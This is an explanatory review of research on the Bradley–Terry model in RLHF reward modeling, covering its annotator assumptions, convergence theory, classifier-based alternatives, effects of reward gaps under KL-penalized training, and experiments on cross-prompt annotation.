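# Rethinking Bradley–Terry models in preference-based reward modeling

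## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about human comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses people prefer. Developers of language models want this number because nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means collecting those judgments, fitting a reward model to them, and then training the language model to score well on it.

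Researchers usually convert judgments like "this one is better" into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn wins and losses into scores. The model has a long record in sport and board games, but its use on text began with much less scrutiny. This matters because training pushes the language model toward whatever the scores reward.

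### From pairs of responses to a reward

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the process into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. Next, they sample pairs of responses to many prompts, have annotators pick the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model to the picks. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Finally, the first language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

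In this last step, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point and is multiplied by a weight λ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the goal as a balance between expected reward and that distance. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point can produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

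Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same scores. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores matters too, because the algorithm weighs each gain in reward against the penalty.

The Bradley–Terry model ties the scores to the annotators' choices. If two responses have rewards r1 and r2, then

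P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first response. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Only the difference matters, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward.

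Training infers the scores from annotators' choices by looking for the reward model with the lowest average loss. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 when the annotator's choice matched the scores and 0.73 when it did not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

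As of late 2026, this loss is still the default for reward models that output a single number. Lambert, in an edition dated 29 November, calls the Bradley–Terry kind "the most common reward model". In the Meta paper *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) treats a transformer with this pairwise loss as the standard recipe and adds terms to it. Variants keep appearing, but none has replaced the standard loss. For Llama 2, Meta's team trained reward models to produce a wider reward gap where annotators had marked a strong preference, then dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

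*RRC* (2026), a paper about reward signals for reinforcement learning, divides today's reward models into scalar ones, which output a single number, and generative ones, which produce a judgment in words. Lambert reports that generative models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood without a separate reward model, training the language model directly on the pairs.

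### A league table and a reward model are different problems

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Hao Sun of the University of Cambridge, Yunyi Shen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jean-François Ton of ByteDance Research examine whether the Bradley–Terry model is sound when there are more responses to score than comparisons to score them with, what could be used instead, and whether the two responses in a comparison must answer the same prompt. They presented the conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), as an oral at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. That version moves some of the groundwork to an appendix.

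Their starting point is a case where the 1952 model works just as its inventors meant it to. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better reply. Each language model is a player, each vote is a match, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, estimate one Bradley–Terry score per player. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, which comes to more than 26,000 matches per model on average. (The site has kept growing: Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the ranking still rests on Bradley–Terry.)

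With that much data, the formula does not have to be true. Chiang and colleagues point out that if real win rates depart from it, their method still finds the best-fitting scores, and robust standard errors still give valid confidence intervals in large samples. Arena also does not have to predict the score of a language model that has not yet been compared with others, because it can wait for votes.

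Reward modeling has neither advantage. Each player is a prompt paired with a response, and it is typically compared only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the best methods that Sun and colleagues cite need on the order of N log³ N. Ignoring constant factors, those figures are about 630 and 15,000 for Arena's 130 players, far below its 1.7 million comparisons. For 100,000 responses, they are about 1.2 million and 150 million, but the developer has only 50,000 comparisons.

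If each response gets its own freely fitted score, the loss for a pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is infinite. No comparison links one pair to another, so the data cannot show whether the winner of one pair is better than the loser of another. The scores would also be useless for new responses from the language model, which are the only ones that matter during training.

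Statisticians faced the same problem in sport, where people want to rate a team before its first match. They solved it by predicting scores from features, such as the team's average height, age and market value, which Sun, Shen and Ton mention in an online summary of the paper. Springall developed this method in 1973 as Bradley–Terry regression, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. If w is the list of weights and x1 and x2 are the features of the two teams, the chance that team 1 wins is σ(w · (x1 − x2)). Every match provides information about the weights, which are the same for all teams. With 2,000 features, there are 2,000 weights to learn, regardless of how many responses annotators have judged.

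For text, the features are an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response together. Sun and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a small neural network and prove that, under certain conditions, its rewards approach the true ones (up to a constant) as the number of comparisons grows. So a shortage of comparisons is not by itself a reason to reject the Bradley–Terry model.

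But regression also assumes that the true reward is a function of the embedding. If two responses have nearly the same embedding even though one gives the right date and the other a wrong one, a smooth reward function will give them nearly the same score, and more comparisons will not help much. Sun and colleagues keep their embeddings fixed. The standard method also fine-tunes the underlying language model, so the embeddings can adapt to what annotators care about, but the proof does not cover that setting.

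With regression, the formula also doesn't require the two responses being compared to answer the same prompt, because each score depends on the position of a prompt and its response in a shared embedding space.

### Where the randomness comes from

All of this takes for granted that annotators' choices follow the formula in the first place. In football, luck is part of the game. When someone compares two paragraphs, it is less clear what plays the part of luck, and Sun and colleagues note that the papers which brought the model into RLHF did not spell it out. They supply three assumptions that are enough to derive it:

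1. Every response to a given prompt has a fixed true utility r.
2. An annotator adds a personal bias b to the utility of each response and picks the response with the larger total. There is no further randomness.
3. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every comparison.

The annotator prefers response 1 when r1 + b1 > r2 + b2, which is the same as b2 − b1 < r1 − r2. A standard logistic variable falls below t with probability σ(t), so the probability of preferring response 1 is σ(r1 − r2), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The 73% from the worked pair therefore means that, of 100 annotators drawn at random, we expect about 73 to pick the first response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also treats reward learning as fitting one score whose predicted percentages match those of the annotator population.

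With three responses, all the pairwise differences in bias can be logistic if the individual biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail (the chance of falling below t is exp(−exp(−t))). The difference between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. A sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic, but Sun and colleagues point out that these two differences are not independent, since both contain the bias on response 2.

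If Δ = r1 − r2 and the bias on response 1 is t, response 1 wins when the bias on response 2 is below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−exp(−t − Δ)). Averaging this probability over t with the Gumbel density exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)) and substituting u = exp(−t) gives the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−Δ))) over u from zero to infinity. Response 1 therefore wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), which is σ(Δ).

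Gaussian biases lead to a different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The chance of preferring response 1 becomes Φ(r1 − r2), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The two models give similar results for moderate reward gaps. If the bias differences have equal spread in both, a gap that gives 73% under Bradley–Terry gives 71% under Thurstone. The relative difference is larger at the extremes. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about 7 times in 1,000 under Bradley–Terry and about 3 under Thurstone. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to easier mathematics and a better fit to data, but the work they cite for the fit is about rating players of games such as chess, so it provides little evidence about people judging text.

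### What this asks of a real annotator

A fixed true utility means that a response has a correct score before anyone reads it, and that the score is the same for every reader. That is easy to accept for a bug fix, but for a birthday poem it means that people who prefer a funny version and people who prefer a tender one are deviating from a common value. Whether such disagreement can count as noise is a larger dispute.

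"Bias" here also covers only quirks that differ between annotators, not habits they share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose every labeler adds 0.5 to the utility of any answer that sounds confident. A confident wrong answer with utility 0.7 then beats a hesitant correct one with utility 1.0 in 55% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. No one could use the comparisons alone to subtract the 0.5 afterwards, and more data would only make the estimate of the inflated utility more precise. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the reward stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using".

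An annotator who compares two fixed totals would also give the same verdict on the same pair every time, and would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Real people get tired and sometimes choose almost at random. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula follows if everyone sees the same utilities and the act of comparing is random. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but repeated labels from the same annotator could be. On a pair where 73% of labels favor one response, annotators would agree with their own earlier verdicts 100% of the time if they compare fixed totals, and about 61% of the time if the comparing is random. The answer would affect how to spend an annotation budget, because asking the same person again can average out random errors but not that person's tastes.

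The logistic assumption is probably the least realistic of the three. It treats an annotator's bias on one comparison as unrelated to their bias on the next, but someone who dislikes long answers will carry that bias through all their labels. It also assumes that the biases have the same spread for every prompt, although annotators disagree much more about poems than about arithmetic. A shared spread of any size would do no harm, because dividing every utility by it restores the standard formula. When the spread varies, the fitted utility gap between two answers is the true gap divided by that prompt's spread. Answers to the same prompt are still ranked correctly, but a fitted gap of 1 between two answers to an arithmetic problem no longer represents the same difference in quality as a fitted gap of 1 between two poems.

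## Theory: convergence, correct ordering and the classifier alternative

Sun, Shen and Ton prove a convergence theorem for recovering the true rewards, including the gaps between them. They then argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order.

### How fast the fitted rewards approach the true ones

The theorem measures error in the preference probabilities. For one comparison, the error is the average of log(true probability / fitted probability) over the two possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. A model that gives almost no chance to an outcome that does occur would make this average explode, so Sun and colleagues cap the logarithm at a constant B. If R is the resulting error averaged over comparisons, then for a large enough number of comparisons n,

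R ≤ C · B · L · log²(n) · 2^(3 + α − (2 + α)s) · n^(−s), where s = (1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d).

Here L is the number of network layers, C is an unspecified constant and d is the length of the embedding. The smoothness β is roughly how many times the true reward function can be differentiated. The tail constant α, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided comparisons are. As t falls, the share of comparisons in which one response's chance of winning is below t must shrink at least as fast as t^α. The theorem also requires a sparse network that grows with n, and training that ends close to the lowest possible loss.

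The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, so the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones, but the bound can shrink very slowly. For α = 1, β = 2, an embedding of 2,048 numbers (a plausible size for a small language model) and 40,000 comparisons (the number in most of the paper's experiments), the exponent on n is −4/2,052, and 40,000 raised to that power is about 0.98. The factor in front of it is about 16, and log²(n) is about 112. Since R can never exceed B, the bound is uninformative unless C is tiny. Halving the 0.98 would take about 10^154 times as many comparisons. With an embedding of only four numbers, the same power of n would be 0.005.

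Even so, 40,000 comparisons may be enough. The bound has to cover every reward function of the given smoothness in 2,048 dimensions, and real ones may be much simpler. If the true reward were a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, the error would shrink roughly like d/n, which is about 0.05 here. But then the simplicity of the reward, rather than the theorem, would explain the success.

A corollary shows how errors in probability become errors in reward gaps, which grow as comparisons become more lopsided. The reward gap is the log-odds of the preference probability p, whose slope is 1/(p(1 − p)). Mistaking 0.500 for 0.505 shifts the inferred gap by 0.02, but mistaking 0.990 for 0.995 shifts it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. This is in tension with their later case for comparing responses across prompts, which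 relies on wider gaps being easier to label. The two recommendations serve different aims, since close pairs help to measure the size of a gap and distant pairs give more reliable labels about its direction.

### Getting only the order right

Order consistency requires only that the learned rewards put any two prompt–response pairs in the same order as the true rewards. The learned reward must therefore be a strictly increasing function of the true reward, but the gaps between rewards can differ. For example, true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 could become learned rewards of 0, 1 and 8.

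Nobody observes the true order, so Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better response with a probability that rises with the reward gap and never falls below one half. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Their Proposition 9 then goes from agreement with the labels to agreement with the truth. Suppose that

- the learned ordering agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15;
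- annotators are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε, except on a fraction κ of pairs.

Then the learned ordering is correct on at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of pairs.

The first condition is very hard to meet. If annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, the true reward function agrees with only 80% of labels, and no model can do better on new comparisons, but the proposition requires more than 85% agreement. In the paper's experiments, simulated annotators mislabel between 5% and 38% of pairs. Even at 5%, the most favorable choice of δ and ε guarantees the correct order on only about 11% of pairs, while random guessing would get 50% right.

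The model can order a pair wrongly only if the pair's label is wrong or the model disagrees with the label. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 5% of the labels, it must order at least 90% of the pairs correctly.

A standard repair works with much noisier labels, provided that annotators are right more than half the time on every pair. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof that, leaving ties aside, a predictor agrees with the labels as often as possible exactly when it matches the majority label on every pair. If the majority is always right, the ordering that agrees best with the labels is the true one, whether annotators err 5% or 38% of the time.

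An ordering that comes close to the best possible agreement with annotators is also mostly correct. Suppose annotators are right 62% of the time on each pair. Ordering a pair against the majority then lowers agreement on that pair by 24 percentage points, so an ordering that falls 2.4 points short of the best possible agreement is wrong on at most 10% of pairs.

The repair cannot correct an error that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident wrong answers, because the ordering that agrees best with their labels ranks the wrong answer first.

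### Does a low loss produce a good order?

Developers minimize the Bradley–Terry loss and expect agreement to improve as the loss falls. They don't maximize agreement directly because it changes only in jumps, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether minimizing the loss improves agreement.

Wills and colleagues apply a classical calibration inequality to preference learning. Let A be a predictor's agreement with the labels and ℓ its average loss, and let A* and ℓ* be the best values that any predictor could reach. Then

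A* − A ≤ √(2(ℓ − ℓ*)).

A loss within 0.005 of the minimum therefore puts agreement within 10 percentage points of the maximum. The inequality applies to any function of a prompt and two responses, including a difference between two rewards. (Whether a difference between two rewards can get close to ℓ* when people disagree is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the standard losses have no useful guarantee of this sort for the kinds of function neural networks compute. Their argument needs only one pair of responses. Suppose everyone prefers the same response, but the two are so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. The best model in the class has a loss of about 0.688, while a model that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of 0.693. The zero-score model is within 0.005 of the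 best, but it ties the two responses, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error.

Both results are correct because they measure the loss against different minimums. An unrestricted predictor could push the score gap in this example to infinity and bring the loss to zero. The all-zero model's loss is 0.693 above that minimum, a gap large enough that the calibration inequality allows its agreement to be arbitrarily bad. Mohri and Zhong instead compare the all-zero model with the best model in the restricted class, whose loss is also far from zero. They note that the classical guarantees hold again when the class contains all functions.

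In practice, a developer who sees the training loss level off cannot tell how close the best available reward model comes to the unrestricted minimum. The loss may have levelled off because the model has captured everything in the labels, or because it cannot separate some of the responses. Failing to separate two paraphrases of the same answer hardly matters, but failing to separate a right date from a wrong one because their embeddings are nearly the same matters a lot.

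Mohri and Zhong restore the guarantee by requiring every model in the class to separate the scores of every pair of responses by at least a margin γ. For the logistic loss, the guarantee gets stronger in proportion to γ. A strict margin is impractical for a neural network because, if its preference between two responses changes as the prompt varies continuously, the score gap must pass through zero. They therefore put the margin into the loss, which penalizes a correct ordering when the gap is too small, and accept an extra error term for margins the model cannot reach. They also show that no margin is needed on a finite set of comparisons if the model can order all of them and scale up its scores, but this requires perfectly consistent labels, which real annotators do not supply.

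### A classifier trained on wins and losses

If only order matters, a developer may not need the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two training examples, with the chosen response labeled "won" and the rejected one labeled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. This works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that scores both responses and subtracts.

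They derive the method from a union bound. A classifier orders a pair correctly if it predicts "won" for the winner and "lost" for the loser. It can fail only by getting at least one of them wrong, so

P(error on the pair) ≤ P(error on response 1) + P(error on response 2).

Reducing the errors on single responses therefore lowers an upper bound on the errors on pairs. The paper states the inequality for agreement instead of error. That version is also true, but it only gives an upper bound on agreement, and raising that bound does not guarantee more agreement.

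Even in the corrected form, the bound is weak when labels are noisy. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and each faces opponents drawn at random from all three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they win 30%, 50% and 70% of their comparisons. The best possible classifier mislabels 36% of single responses, because the middle response wins half the time. The union bound then allows errors on up to 73% of pairs.

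The log-odds give a better reason to expect the method to work, because they keep the responses in the correct order. A well-fitted classifier estimates each response's win rate, and the log-odds of the three win rates are −0.87, 0 and 0.87, so the gaps shrink only from 1 to 0.87. With true rewards of 0, 1 and 8, the log-odds are −1.06, −0.36 and 1.61. The gap of 7 shrinks to about 2 because the best response already wins nearly every comparison with the others, so a higher reward can barely raise its win rate.

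Sun and colleagues link the two kinds of reward in Proposition 24, which shows that a response's log-odds of winning are at least its Bradley–Terry reward minus a constant. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the constant is 1.31, and the resulting lower bounds of −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69 are each below the actual log-odds. But lower bounds do not determine the order of the scores. If one response must score at least 1 and another at least 0, the first could score 1 and the second 5.

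Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, treat this inequality as a proof that classifier log-odds preserve the Bradley–Terry order, and use the log-odds to choose between lines of reasoning. Their conclusion holds under another assumption in their proof, that every response faces opponents from the same pool. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so its average chance of winning over a shared pool is also higher. But they train their classifier on answers that are either correct and long or wrong and short, with no opponents, so the theorem does not apply to it.

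Standard preference data lacks the shared pool because annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt's responses have rewards of 3 and 2, and another's have rewards of 0 and −1. The response with reward 2 is compared only with a better one and wins 27% of the time, while the response with reward 0 is compared only with a worse one and wins 73% of the time. A classifier that learns these win rates ranks the response with reward 0 above the one with reward 2.

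This violates Sun and colleagues' definition of order consistency, which includes pairs from different prompts. It does no harm to best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt, and these share a pool. It would matter to a developer who used one score threshold to filter answers to different prompts. Such a threshold is also unsafe for a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on same-prompt pairs, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The data therefore do not determine how rewards compare across prompts.

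### When order is not enough

Sun and colleagues claim that order is sufficient for sampling-based methods such as best-of-N, and for some simple decision problems. They are right about best-of-N, which uses only the order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also states that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, where accuracy is the share of pairs ordered correctly.

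Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is different. The policy (the language model in training) that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r/λ),

where λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives three responses equal probability, and λ = 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best response ends up with 67% of the probability. With rewards of 0, 1 and 8, which have the same order, it gets 99.9%. If the 8 is the true reward and a classifier supplies the log-odds computed above, the share falls to 83%.

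Tuning λ can't generally undo this. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by it, and adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the policy. But no change in λ can make rewards of 0, 1 and 8 give the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because the ratio between the two gaps is different. The order of the rewards is enough to determine the policy only as λ approaches zero and all the probability goes to the top response, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

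Gaps also affect how quickly training progresses. Razin and colleagues study the variance of the reward over responses the policy is likely to produce. When the variance is low, these responses get nearly the same score, and the gradient almost vanishes. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable probability, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

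They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. One reward model kept the true order but shrank the gaps between rewards, so it was 100% accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11 after they put all the models on a common scale. Five reward models trained in the usual way ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Over six passes through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

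Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to make the point, so the exact figures mean little. Accuracy still mattered, since the average of accuracy and variance correlated with the gain at 0.94, better than variance alone, and long training on an inaccurate reward can eventually lower the true reward. But the experiment rules out the idea that only a reward model's ordering of responses matters for reinforcement learning.

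Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that even if gaps matter, a developer does not have to assume the Bradley–Terry formula or any other specific link function (the curve that turns a reward gap into a choice probability). He assumes only that the chance of preferring one response depends on the reward gap through some unknown increasing curve. He also fixes how far the policy may move from its starting point, instead of fixing λ. The best policy then stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, or if a constant is added to every reward for a given prompt.

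Comparisons can reveal the relative spacing of rewards without a known curve, because gaps add up. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. If the curve is strictly increasing, equal percentages mean equal gaps, so the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. With enough different responses, such chains determine all the relative spacings. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would therefore produce different comparison data from rewards of 0, 1 and 8, and a method that keeps only the order discards this difference.

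Kallus develops three ways to train a policy on this principle. One fits the curve and the policy together, one estimates the curve by regression as training proceeds, and one ranks comparisons against each other. He proves that all three converge to the best policy under his assumptions, with explicit rates for the last two. He also compares them with DPO, which assumes a logistic curve, in a simulation with 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses. All four methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the true curve moved away from logistic, DPO got worse, and so did the ranking method, whose practical version also uses a logistic loss. The regression method did best throughout.

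The drawback is that a single curve must hold for every prompt, which fails if annotators disagree more about poems than about arithmetic. In that case, chains of comparisons on one prompt still give the right relative spacings, but estimating one curve from pooled prompts would distort them.

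## Experiments: training objectives and annotation designs compared

In theory, a Bradley–Terry network and an ordinary classifier can both learn to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues trained more than 12,000 small reward models to find out which ranks them better when labels are scarce or unreliable. They also tested an annotation design in which the two responses being compared answer different prompts instead of the same one.

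### How the runs worked

The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. Six language models answered them: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3 8B, and a version of each fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. Each model wrote 10 responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

An existing reward model, called the golden reward model, scored these responses in place of human annotators. A simulated annotator then picked the better of two responses with probability σ(k·Δr), where Δr is the gap between their golden scores and k is the annotator's precision. Sun and colleagues used six values of k from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. If the golden scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 30% of labels would be wrong at the default of k = 1 and about 9% at k = 5. The number of labeled comparisons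 ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

Gemma 2B turned each prompt and response into a fixed embedding, and three learners worked from the embeddings:

- a three-layer neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss;
- a network of the same design, trained as a classifier on wins and losses;
- LightGBM, a widely used program that builds a classifier out of many decision trees.

A run took less than 30 minutes on one processor core, so the team could repeat every setup with five random seeds. They used one default configuration per learner and did not tune it.

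The experiments tested each trained reward model with best-of-N selection (N = 500). For each test prompt, the model selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the golden reward model then scored that response.

### Classifiers against Bradley–Terry

At the default noise level, the classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry network, whether they had 5,000 labels or 40,000. Their performance also fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, which by the estimate above means k = 5 or 10.

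The paper gives these outcomes only as plots, so it is hard to say how large the classifiers' advantage is. Sun and colleagues are more modest in their online summary, where they call the two approaches "comparable" in most experiments and claim an advantage for classifiers only when labels are noisy or scarce.

"Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" repeats the comparison on prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and classifiers again do better overall. But it reuses the golden reward model from the Helpful runs, so these checks don't show whether the result holds with a different golden reward model.

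The classifiers' win is a little surprising, because the simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with every reward multiplied by k. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore the correct likelihood for these labels, and with enough data and good enough embeddings, no other method should beat it. The classifiers probably did better because of how the methods handle limited data. Overfitting to wrong labels is a plausible cause, in which case a better-regularized Bradley–Terry network might match the classifiers. Sun and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that tuning would very likely improve the results.

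The experiments don't test whether the Bradley–Terry formula holds for people. They vary the amount of noise but not its form, and the simulated annotator's errors are always independent, unlike those of a person with settled tastes.

The learners also differ from the reward models that developers use, which normally fine-tune the whole language model. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds in *Reusing Embeddings*, again with a golden reward model as annotator. With 10,000 training examples, LightGBM took 8 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a GPU. The embedding-based models performed about as well as the fine-tuned Gemma 2B on Harmless but worse on Helpful, where Gemma gained more from additional and cleaner labels. A training objective that performs best on frozen embeddings may not perform best when the whole model is fine-tuned.

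Sun and colleagues also did not run any reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning a language model for each of 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute. Reward gaps also matter in reinforcement learning, so a classifier that does better in best-of-500 sampling could still be the worse choice there.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons, which both training methods can use, should be easier to label.

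Suppose the rewards of the responses to each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and k = 1. The reward gap between two random responses to one prompt then has a standard deviation of √2, and the annotator labels 72.5% of pairs correctly. (The paper reports 67.5%, but its formula for the distribution gives 72.5%. The reported figure corresponds to a gap with half the variance.) If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between responses to two random prompts has a standard deviation of 2, and the share of correct labels rises to 77.8%.

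The paper's Theorem 11 extends this to other reward distributions. Cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels under two conditions. First, each prompt's rewards follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape, though the center and width can differ between prompts. Second, the annotator's accuracy rises with the reward gap, with diminishing returns.

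The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the difference between two draws has the same shape of distribution as a single draw. This is true of normal distributions but not of symmetric, single-peaked distributions in general. The theorem's conclusion still holds, for reward distributions of any shape. By a classical criterion of George Pólya, one minus such an accuracy curve behaves like a measure of similarity between rewards, and two random draws from one distribution are, on average, at least as similar as draws from two different ones.

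Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs, and this also held on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. To find out why, Sun and colleagues built two artificial datasets by ranking the ten responses to each prompt with the golden reward model. The "similar" dataset used the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, while the "diversified" dataset used the best and worst.

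Cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal when responses were similar, a setting in which same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model. Most of this advantage disappeared when responses were diversified, though cross-prompt pairs did no evident harm. Across all setups, cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt pairs had smaller reward gaps.

Sun and colleagues also report that randomly chosen pairs had average reward gaps close to those of the similar pairs, and infer that ordinary annotation suffers from the same lack of variety. This seems overstated. If the rewards of ten responses are normally distributed, the expected gap is 0.25 standard deviations between the middle two, 1.13 between a random two and 3.08 between the best and worst. Random pairs would then be closer to the similar pairs than to the diversified ones, but their gap would still be more than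 four times that of the similar pairs.

### Which pairs are worth labeling

The convergence theory favored close pairs over easy ones. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a follow-up by the same authors, studies which pairs to label using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information an observation provides about a model's weights.

If the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight, one comparison provides information equal to

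d² · p(1 − p),

where d is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the chance that the first wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the outcome is a coin flip, 0.20 when one side wins 73% of the time and only 0.01 at 99%. It favors close pairs, but d² favors responses that differ a lot. With one feature, the best compromise is a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

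With many features, the two factors conflict less, because two responses can differ in many ways and still be almost equally good. Shen and colleagues therefore look for pairs with varied embeddings and moderate reward gaps. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the batch of comparisons that gives the most precise joint estimate of the weights in the network's last layer.

Researchers compared eight rules for selecting which pairs to label, using the Harmless and Helpful datasets, three language models, and a simulated annotator based on golden rewards. In each round, they used a rule to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, labeled them with the simulated annotator, and retrained the reward model. D-optimality and a variant that accounts for earlier labels gave the best and most stable results. These two rules also did better with smaller batches and more frequent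 retraining.

Cross-prompt pairs improved efficiency in most cases. The largest gain was with entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose outcome the current reward model predicts with the least certainty. Because this rule avoids easy pairs, its gain suggests that ease of labeling is not the main reason cross-prompt pairs help. A more likely reason is that answers to different prompts differ in more features, so even a closely matched pair provides new information about the weights.

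### What a cross-prompt label means

These experiments used a golden reward model to compare answers to different prompts, and it is not obvious that such comparisons are meaningful. If the model was trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, as reward models usually are, its training data did not determine how far its rewards on one prompt are offset from those on another. These offsets come from its architecture, its starting weights and how it happened to generalize across prompts.

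Developers can even choose the offsets for convenience. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a prompt-dependent shift that brings the average reward on every prompt close to zero, which helps to stabilize training. In the bell-curve example, such a shift would cut the accuracy of cross-prompt labels from 77.8% to 72.5%, the same as for same-prompt labels, even though the golden reward model would still rank the answers to each prompt as before. So at least part of the theoretical advantage of cross-prompt labels can depend on an arbitrary feature of the judge.

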